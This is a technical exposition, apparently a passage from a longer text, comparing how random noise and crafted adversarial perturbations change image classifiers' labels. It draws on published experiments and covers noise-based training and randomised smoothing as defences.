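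Let n be the unit vector pointing from the input straight toward the decision boundary, and let r be the distance to the boundary. Any perturbation δ has a part along n, of size n·δ, and a part parallel to the boundary. The parallel part has no effect on the label, however long it is. The label changes when n·δ exceeds r. An attacker can put the whole perturbation along n, so a length just over r is enough.

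For Gaussian noise, n·δ = Σᵢ nᵢδᵢ is a sum of independent normal numbers with variances nᵢ²σ². The squares of n's entries add up to 1, so the sum has variance σ². The part of the noise along n is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, whichever way n points, and

P(label changes) = P(n·δ > r) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

The input dimension d does not appear in this formula, but it matters when comparing lengths. The noise has a length L of about σ√d, and typically only σ of that lies along n, which is one part in 388 for an ImageNet image. In terms of L, the flip probability is Φ(−r√d/L).

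The table applies the formula to an image with r = 0.5.

| σ | In brightness steps | Flip probability | Length for CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | Length for ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 4 | about 10⁻²²² | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | 13 | about 10⁻²³ | 2.8 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 | 39 |
| 0.215 | 55 | 1% | 12 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 16% | 28 | 194 |

To flip the label even 1% of the time, the noise on an ImageNet image needs a length of about 83, which is 167 times the length of the crafted perturbation. Stronger noise raises the probability further, but never above 50%, because half of all noise samples move the image away from the boundary. (The table ignores clipping to the valid brightness range, which would shorten the noise in the last rows considerably.)

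An example with only a few inputs can make random noise seem far more likely to change the label than it is with a realistic number of inputs. If the noise has the same typical length r as the smallest crafted perturbation, its standard deviation per input is σ = r/√d, where d is the number of inputs, and the probability that it flips the label is Φ(−√d). That probability is about 4% with three inputs and around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

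### Random signs under an ℓ∞ budget

For an ℓ∞ budget, the fairest comparison is between FGSM and random signs, which match it in both norms. With random signs sᵢ, the first-order change in the loss is

ε Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ.

This averages zero, and its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂. FGSM's gain of ε‖g‖₁ is larger than the typical random one by a factor of

‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂.

The factor is 1 if only one input value has a nonzero derivative, and √d if all the derivatives have the same magnitude. If the entries of g follow a normal distribution, it is close to √(2d/π), or about 310 for an ImageNet image and 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. A sum of d terms of similar size grows in proportion to d when they all have the same sign, but only to √d when the signs are random, because most of the terms cancel. In the three-input network the factor was 5.5/3.64 ≈ 1.5, which is why one of the eight sign patterns could change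 the label.

Measurements on real networks give a somewhat smaller factor than the Gaussian estimate. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained 45 small convolutional networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each network by moving images along the input gradient and reported the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the successful perturbations. A perturbation parallel to g has the same ratio of norms as g, so dividing the average ℓ1 norm by the average ℓ2 norm estimates the ratio for g. The result is between 31 and 35 for every pair of classes.

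Those gradients are therefore more concentrated on a minority of the pixel values than normally distributed numbers would be. The attacker's advantage is still very large. With a factor of 33, the chance that random signs achieve at least a third of FGSM's first-order gain is below 10⁻²⁶, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms.

### The √d gap in simple classifiers

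Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations grows as √d for linear classifiers, where d is the input dimension. They measured robustness to noise by the greatest length at which random perturbations change the label at most a chosen share of the time. For a share of 1% and a large d, their theorem puts this length between about 0.31√d and 0.69√d times the distance to the boundary. The half-space formula gives √d/2.33 ≈ 0.43√d, which is within that range.

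They then measured both lengths on linear support vector machines (SVMs), which have a flat boundary, and polynomial SVMs, which have a curved one. The SVMs told handwritten 4s from 5s. Each image has 784 pixels, so the formula predicts that noise must be 28/2.33 ≈ 12 times as long as the smallest crafted perturbation.

| Classifier | Average crafted perturbation | Average noise length for 1% flips | Ratio |
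|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| Polynomial SVM, degree 2 | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| Polynomial SVM, degree 3 | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |

The linear result matches the prediction to within rounding, and the curved boundaries do not change the ratio much. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every digit image to an ℓ2 length of 1, so the noise that flipped 1% of labels was about as long as the image for the linear SVM and more than twice as long for the other two classifiers.

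### The best perturbation in a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an attacker who is limited to m random directions but can choose the best combination of them. This is an ordinary attack when m equals the input dimension d, and random noise with adjustable length and sign when m = 1.

For a flat boundary, only the part of n that lies inside the random subspace is of any use. Its length is typically √(m/d), because a random subspace with m of the d dimensions captures on average a share m/d of n's squared length. The best perturbation points along this part of n, and each unit of its length moves the image √(m/d) towards the boundary. It therefore needs a length of about

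r√(d/m).

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one that changes the label. If the smallest is far too small for people to see, one ten times as long may be invisible too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier vulnerable to crafted perturbations is also vulnerable to perturbations that are mostly random and only slightly adversarial.

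The law is less precise when m, the number of random directions, is small. A single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away, or not at all if the boundary curves. With hundreds of random directions, these extreme cases average out.

#### How flat the boundary has to be

The same law holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is low enough. A perturbation of length r√(d/m) moves the image mostly sideways, parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its flat approximation by about t²/2R. With t = r√(d/m), the departure is

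(r²/2R)·(d/m),

which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/2m. Directions that are closer to pure noise need a flatter boundary, since the perturbation travels further before it gets across.

The condition that the 2016 paper proves sufficient has the same form. Let κ be 1/R at the most sharply curved point of the boundary between the image's class and another class. The theorem requires

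κr ≤ 0.2·m/(ζd)

for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter, where r is the distance to that class's boundary and ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The necessary length is then between 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m), up to further constants that are also close to 1 for large m.

At m/d = 1/100, the condition requires a radius of curvature of at least 500r. For a single random direction on an ImageNet image, it requires at least 750,000r, and because ζ is far above 1 when m = 1, the actual requirement is much stricter. Real boundaries may not meet this condition, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, and it depends on the most sharply curved point of the whole boundary.

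#### The law on real networks

To test the law, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label, with and without restricting it to a random subspace. They used a method similar to DeepFool and 1,000 images for each network. The table gives the measured ratio of the two lengths divided by √(d/m), so 1.00 means perfect agreement with the law. The number after ± is the standard deviation across images. VGG-F and VGG-19 are convolutional networks for ImageNet.

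| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

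The agreement is very good for such a simple law. With 1,000 images, the 4% excess for the two ImageNet networks is too large to be due to chance. Either the boundaries bend slightly away from the image or the search inside the subspace stops slightly too far out.

The table stops at m/d = 1/100, where the perturbation is about 10r long, so it does not test pure noise. A perturbation in a single random direction would have to be about 55r long for a CIFAR-10 image and 388r for an ImageNet one, and the boundary might look quite different at that distance. The paper does show one image at m = 1, where clearly visible noise makes VGG-F label a cauliflower as an artichoke. At m = 10, a much fainter change produces the same wrong label.

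The researchers also plotted slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries were nearly flat except at corners, where those with two different classes met. Curvature estimated from one of these plots satisfied the condition down to m/d of about 1/1,000, although the researchers acknowledge that a two-dimensional slice does not measure κ. The boundary can also look different in different slices. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows that the boundary near one image is sharply curved in some slices, flat in others, and very far from the image in a slice along two random directions.

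### Two thousand random perturbations per image

Sutton and colleagues tested random perturbations directly, though only up to ten times the length of a successful attack. They start from a theorem about a flat boundary. Let n be the number of input values (d above), ε the distance to the boundary (r above), and δ the radius of a ball around the image, with δ at least as large as ε. If the perturbed image is a uniformly random point of this ball, then

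P(label changes) ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The proof compares volumes. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and the cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²). The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cap's share of the original ball is at most half of (√(δ² − ε²)/δ)ⁿ.

This agrees closely with the Gaussian formula. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so random points in the ball have length close to δ. When δ is much larger than ε, the bound is approximately ½exp(−nε²/2δ²), a standard upper bound on Φ(−ε√n/δ). For a fixed ratio of δ to ε, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

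The researchers moved each correctly classified image along its input gradient by each of 256 evenly spaced distances up to 5, and recorded the shortest that changed the label. They considered an image vulnerable if any of these distances worked. For each vulnerable image, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the recorded distance, and counted the image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

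They also trained networks on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and used two pretrained ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes. The table gives results on test images, with flips as a share of the images open to attack. The figures for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

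| Images and network | Accuracy | Open to attack | Flipped at 2× length | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

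On ResNet50, a short step along the gradient changed the label of 94.2% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long, on each of those images, and only 2.5% of them changed label at least once. The chance that any single random perturbation changes the label is lower still, because one success in 2,000 was enough to count. The researchers suggest that ImageNet networks changed labels less often than the others because ImageNet's input dimension is much higher, as the theorem would predict.

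### More flips than a flat boundary allows

In the CIFAR-10 results, labels flipped far more often than the flat-boundary theory predicts. If the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack would flip the label with probability Φ(−√3,072/10) = Φ(−5.54), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per draw. The chance of even one flip in 2,000 draws would be about 0.003%, but the networks' labels flipped on 40.57% of the images.

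That median covers only the nine pairs with consecutive numbers. Over all 45 pairs the median is 29%, and individual pairs range from 4.7% to 59%. Even the lowest figure is more than a thousand times the prediction.

The most likely reason is that the attack overestimated r. It computed the gradient once and followed it in a straight line, so the length it recorded is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Small changes in this distance greatly change the flip probability, as the next table shows for noise at ten times the recorded length.

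| True r as a share of the attack's estimate | Flip probability per draw | Chance of at least one flip in 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.0028 | 99.6% |

If the true distance were half the attack's estimate for every image, nearly all of them would flip at least once. The observed 40.57% would follow if the true distance were half the estimate for about two images in five and close to the estimate for the rest. It would also follow if the true distance were about 0.63 times the estimate for every image.

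Errors of this size are plausible for a one-gradient attack. In the three-input network, DeepFool's first step overestimated the distance by almost half. The CIFAR-10 attack also missed some misclassifications. For the median pair of classes, it found no misclassification with perturbations of length up to 5 for about 10% of the test images, and for frogs and ships this rose to 30%. A length of 5 is ten times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget, and these networks had no defence against attacks.

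For a picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the attack's length changed the label, and for a picture of an aeroplane, 4 did. If the decision boundary were flat, those rates would correspond to true distances to the boundary of about 0.31 and 0.52 times the attack's estimates.

If the boundary is flat, noise no longer than the true r cannot flip any images, but for some pairs of classes up to 0.26% of the images flipped when the noise was as long as the attack's perturbation. The spacing of the tested lengths probably explains these flips. The shortest nonzero length that the attack tried was about 0.02, so an image almost on the boundary would get that value even if its true r was 0.001, and noise of that length could easily push it across.

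#### Whether curvature could explain the flips

Alternatively, the attack's estimates may be right and the boundaries may curve towards the images. Noise of length 10r moves an image almost 10r sideways. Over that distance, the boundary would have to come about 0.37r closer to match the CIFAR-10 flip rate. Setting t²/2R = 0.37r with t = 10r gives a radius of curvature R ≈ 135r, which is a gentle curve.

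The boundary would need this much curvature on average over thousands of directions. A few sharply curved directions would not be enough, because the noise moves the image only about 10r/√3,072 ≈ 0.18r along any one of them. The boundary also cannot curve too sharply towards the image at the point nearest to it, or it would come closer than r.

The subspace measurements give some evidence against such a curve. If LeNet's boundaries on CIFAR-10 curved towards the image with a radius of 135r, a perturbation in a random 1% of the dimensions would reach them at about 7.8r instead of 10r. The ratio in the table would be about 0.78, but Fawzi and colleagues measured 1.10. This evidence is only indirect, because LeNet is a different network from the ones that flipped and separated ten classes instead of two.

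The strength of some of the noise supports the curvature explanation, because a flat approximation is hard to trust at that size. The noise added to the cat image had a length of 19.41, equivalent to a σ of 0.35 or about 89 brightness steps. The researchers did not clip the result to the valid range before classification, so the network was labelling an input far outside its training data.

The Fashion-MNIST result may be evidence of curvature in the opposite direction, depending on how the researchers added the noise. If the noise had 784 independent values, a flat boundary predicts that more than 99% of the labels would flip at ten times the attack's length, but only 57.43% did. An overestimate of r cannot explain this, since a smaller r would mean even more flips, so the boundary would have to bend away from many images. But the researchers copied each grey value into three colour channels.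 If the noise differed between channels, it had 2,352 independent values and the prediction falls to about 0.1%, so more labels flipped than predicted, as on CIFAR-10.

An overestimated r is therefore the better explanation for most of the CIFAR-10 flips, though curvature may contribute. Repeating the experiment with a stronger search for the smallest perturbation, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, would help separate the two explanations. If the new estimates of r were about half the old ones, few flips would remain for curvature to explain.

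### When noise does find the errors

Even in high dimensions, random noise rarely changes the label only when the distance r to the boundary is large compared with the part of the noise that points towards the boundary. That part is about L/√d for noise of length L. Sutton and colleagues give an example in which r shrinks as fast as L/√d as d grows, and the contrast between crafted perturbations and noise disappears.

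In one example, a flat boundary cuts a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions in half. Each half is one class, so a classifier that uses the cut as its boundary is always right. In high dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume is close to the cut, and a random point is typically about 1/√d from it.

Noise of length L moves the point towards or away from the boundary by about L/√d. Both quantities shrink at the same rate, so d cancels. For large d, the distance behaves like |Z|/√d and the noise's movement like LW/√d, where Z and W are independent standard normal numbers. The label changes when LW exceeds |Z|, which has probability

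arctan(L)/π.

With L = 1, that is 25% in either a thousand or a million dimensions. In simulations with 10,000 points, flip rates also stayed roughly constant as d increased.

The contrast between random noise and adversarial attacks returns if each half moves back from the boundary by a fixed distance ε. Every point then has an r of at least ε, while the noise's movement towards the boundary still shrinks as 1/√d. The flip probability is at most ¼(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), which tends to zero as n grows.

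Random noise can also fail where crafted perturbations succeed when the classes overlap. In another of the paper's models, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely, but in high dimensions nearly all the points in each ball lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, about 0.05 from the boundary. The classifier is therefore almost always right, and a crafted perturbation slightly longer than 0.05 changes almost any label. For random noise of length 2.5, fifty times that distance, a normal approximation gives a flip probability of about 3% in 10,000 input dimensions and 3 × 10⁻¹³ in 150,528.

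If an image classifier's r shrank as in the half-ball example, the classifier would fail under noise too faint to see. For an image with r ≈ 0.009, noise with σ equal to one brightness step would change the label 1% of the time.

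## What errors under noise reveal about errors nearby

Image classifiers tolerate faint noise, but strong noise causes many errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an Inception v3 network that labelled 75.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 40.3% across the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from about 95% on unaltered images to 59.3% under shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes classifiers with ordinary training as not inherently robust to Gaussian noise.

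### From an error rate to a distance

In the half-space model, noise changes the label with probability Φ(−r/σ). Ford and colleagues use the same relation in reverse. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then the nearest error is at a distance of

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error about 0.23 from the image. This estimate needs no gradients, only a count of errors among random samples.

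A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, and a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error is. If the image had three inputs, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, and most noisy copies would be closer to the image than the nearest error is.

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate under noise falls. At σ = 0.1, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48.

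### How closely networks follow the formula

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest the original image. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one each trained on ordinary images, noisy images and images with crafted perturbations, and two ImageNet networks, one trained with noise and one without.

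Most results lie close to the line r = 2.33σ that a flat boundary would give. The network trained on crafted perturbations departs from it the most, and its errors are farther away than the line predicts. The published plots show medians of groups of 50 images, so individual images may fit less well. The researchers limited PGD to perturbations of length 1, so the comparison does not test the formula at larger distances.

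At σ = 0.05, a model misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. At σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that class, and a targeted PGD attack reached that class at 0.189.

The same photograph also had a much closer error. An untargeted attack made the network label it "indri", a species of lemur, with a perturbation of length 0.024. If a flat boundary were that close, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The paper does not give the actual share, so it is unclear whether the formula works for this class.

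A further test on the CIFAR-10 image gives more direct evidence that the errors found by noise and by PGD lie in the same region. Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy copies that the network had misclassified. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network misclassified it too. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary, which differ from copy to copy, and keeps the part towards the boundary, which the errors share. In the half-space model, the average of several errors is always an error. If the errors had been in scattered pockets around the image, the network would probably have classified their average correctly.

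These results may also help explain the unexpectedly frequent label flips that Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Distances found with PGD instead of their one-gradient attack are close to what the noise errors predict, although they were measured on different networks. This makes an overestimated r a more likely main explanation than curved boundaries.

### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves

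The formula for r assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. It is similar to the result that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. The inequality shows that, among all sets of errors that contain a share μ of an image's noisy copies, a half-space keeps the remaining copies farthest from an error.

The share of noisy copies within a distance t of an error is therefore at least

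Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Setting this to one half gives t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. If 1% of the noisy copies cause errors at σ = 0.1, then at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

The theorem does not give the distance from the unaltered image to the nearest error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier were right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies would fall more than 5.71 from the image and be misclassified. A typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the unaltered image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

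The title of Ford and colleagues' paper therefore rests on both a mathematical result and a measured one. The error rate mathematically implies that errors lie close to noisy images. Measurements show that errors also lie close to ordinary images, which depends on the boundaries of real networks being roughly flat.

The researchers also measured how close networks come to the theorem's limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the greatest possible for their error rates, so reshaping the error region without lowering the error rate would increase it little. A network has to make far fewer errors in noise to move them much farther from noisy images. At σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

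### Two concentric spheres

A similar argument can connect nearby errors to ordinary test errors, with no added noise, if the data have a suitable shape. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem called "adversarial spheres". The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a random point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3.

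They proved that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of only 0.10. The best place for the errors is a cap around one pole. But almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to extend nearly that far.

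One network in 500 dimensions made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but PGD still found errors, even when every altered point had to stay on its original sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Across 60 networks of three designs, the distances to the nearest errors found were close to the theoretical limit whenever the researchers could measure the error rate.

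One of these designs has a boundary simple enough to inspect, an ellipsoid with 500 axes. The classifier is perfect if every axis has a length between the two radii. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it got at least 325 axes wrong, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. The mistakes along different axes largely cancel at a random point, but an attacker can move the point towards a single bad axis, where nothing cancels the mistake.

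Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere. Using MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors consisting of all images on one side of a plane, which they placed at right angles to a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The set contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A test error of about 1% therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are in real MNIST networks.

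A second cut, in a direction with little variation, contained 0.01% of the digits and was only 0.084 away on average. So the link between test error and distance depends heavily on where the errors lie relative to the variation in the data. The theorem about Gaussian noise avoids this problem because the tester chooses the noise, so its distribution is exactly Gaussian whatever the images look like. But the theorem applies only to images with that noise added.

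### What training on noise achieves

If errors under noise and errors nearby are closely related, training a network on noisy images should make it harder to attack. How much it helps has varied between experiments.

As a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, or with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25. Training on noise made almost no difference to the error rates under FGSM with ε = 0.25, which were 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, compared with 89.4% without noise in training.

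Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy images, drawing a new noise strength σ for each image between 0 and an upper limit, which was 0.4 for the networks in their main comparison. This moderately increased both the noise that the networks could tolerate and the average distance to the nearest error. Training on crafted perturbations increased the distance more.

Sutton and colleagues concluded that adding noise during training gives little protection against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy. They trained two-class CIFAR-10 networks with noise of fixed strength. The table shows their test results, averaged over the nine pairs of consecutively numbered classes. The attack is again a single step of length up to 5 along the gradient.

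| Noise in training | Accuracy | Open to attack | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Uniform, up to ±0.1 per value | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Random point in a ball of radius 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| Uniform, up to ±0.5 per value | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |

Sutton and colleagues observe that attacks on noise-trained networks got longer as the noise got stronger, but that the longest successful attacks were on networks trained without noise. The likelier explanation is that training on noise made the attack work better, although the figures taken literally mean that it brought the boundary closer. Noise in training may smooth the loss around each image, which would make a single gradient a better guide and reduce the overestimate of r. This would also explain why the attack succeeded on more images after training with noise. Only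 a stronger attack on the same networks could confirm this explanation.

#### Why the results differ

The attack budgets explain much of the disagreement. Training on noise seems to move the boundary by a few σ at most. Ford and colleagues showed the network each CIFAR-10 image 200 times, with new noise each time, so an error that affects fewer than one noisy copy in 200 will usually appear at most once for that image. In the half-space model, an error rate of one in 200 corresponds to r ≈ 2.6σ, or 0.26 at σ = 0.1. This limit is rough, because the loss also penalises correct but uncertain answers, and a network can apply what it learns from one image to others.

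A gain of that size shows up in a measurement of the distance to the nearest error, but not in the MNIST experiment, where FGSM could use a perturbation of length 7, or in a count of every success up to length 5.

The noise-trained networks still had many errors close to their test images. For one CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error to each of these images is within 0.31, which is inside RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the nearest error to be more than 0.5 away, the error rate would have to be below three in ten million.

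Networks can also learn to classify noisy training images without learning to classify new noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at several strengths of noise and tested each network at the strength it was trained on.

| σ in training and testing | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
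| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

How much accuracy a network loses on clean images depends on how the researchers applied the noise during training. Sutton and colleagues used the same strength throughout, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all noise of a given strength has about the same length. Their training therefore included almost no clean images. Ford and colleagues varied the strength down to zero, and their ImageNet network lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

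Image size probably matters too. On CIFAR-10 pictures with slightly reduced contrast, the network trained with σ up to 0.4 was right 76.5% of the time and the ordinary network 94.7%. Noise with the same σ hides more of a 32×32 picture than of a large photograph, in which many pixels show each detail.

Tolerance of one kind of noise also carries over poorly to other image changes. The noise-trained Inception v3 was 57% accurate under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when the researchers added the noise to the pixel values in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG versions, which look almost the same to people. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, noise training with σ up to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 18.0%.

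### Noise accuracy as a check on defences

Accuracy under noise can help expose gradient masking. A defence that really moves the decision boundary away from images should usually reduce errors under noise too. Masking leaves those errors in place, and random noise can still trigger them because it doesn't depend on gradients.

Ford and colleagues applied this check to several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken. The defences included reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, removing noise before classification, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check would have given their designers an early warning, and it takes far less computation than a strong attack.

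A truly robust network can still fail the check. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on crafted perturbations withstands strong attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. But Ford and colleagues found that it classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, the robust network classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary one 81.4%.

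The robust network appears to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes most changes of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 changes about a third of the pixels by more than that. Thresholding also makes the network highly nonlinear, so the half-space model does not apply. A poor result in noise is therefore only a reason to test a defence harder. A good result does not prove robustness, since networks trained on noise do well on this check but become only moderately more robust to attacks.

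### Randomised smoothing

Training on noise gives no guarantee against attacks, but a second use of noise, at prediction time, can provide one. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in the form now common in 2019, an ordinary network called the base classifier labels many noisy copies of an image. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often:

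ĝ(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c),

where f is the base classifier and η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This smoothed classifier comes with a radius around each image within which no perturbation, crafted or random, can change its label.

#### Where the radius comes from

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of x the label A. Suppose an attacker moves x by a perturbation δ of length t. This shifts the centre of the noise by δ but leaves its shape unchanged. Let u be the displacement of a noisy copy from the original x in the direction of δ. Then u is normal with standard deviation σ, and the attack changes its mean from 0 to t.

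The attacker gains most if the base classifier gives label A to exactly those points that become less likely after the move. Those are the points with low u. The worst case is therefore a half-space, in which the base classifier answers A whenever

u ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p).

This contains a share p of the noisy copies before the move and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ) of them after it. Any other region with the same p would lose no more, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Label A keeps more than half of the probability as long as

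t < σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", the smoothed classifier returns "cat" for every image within 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16 of this one. That radius is more than twice RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

When no label has a majority, or when the second most common label is well below 1 − p, a more general formula helps. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives it as

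radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common label and p₂ is an upper bound on that of the next. The argument is the same, with a second half-space for the rival label, whose probability rises as the first one falls.

With μ = 1 − p, the simpler radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance estimated from an ordinary network's errors under noise. That estimate is right only if the network's boundary is nearly flat, but for the smoothed classifier the same distance is a guaranteed minimum, whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary. The base classifier itself can still have errors much closer to the image.

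#### Certified results

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several earlier methods that use Laplace or uniform noise, instead of Gaussian noise, to give guarantees in the ℓ1 norm.

| Images and smoothing noise | Base classifier trained on noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
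|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | no | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | yes | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace (2020 method) | yes | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
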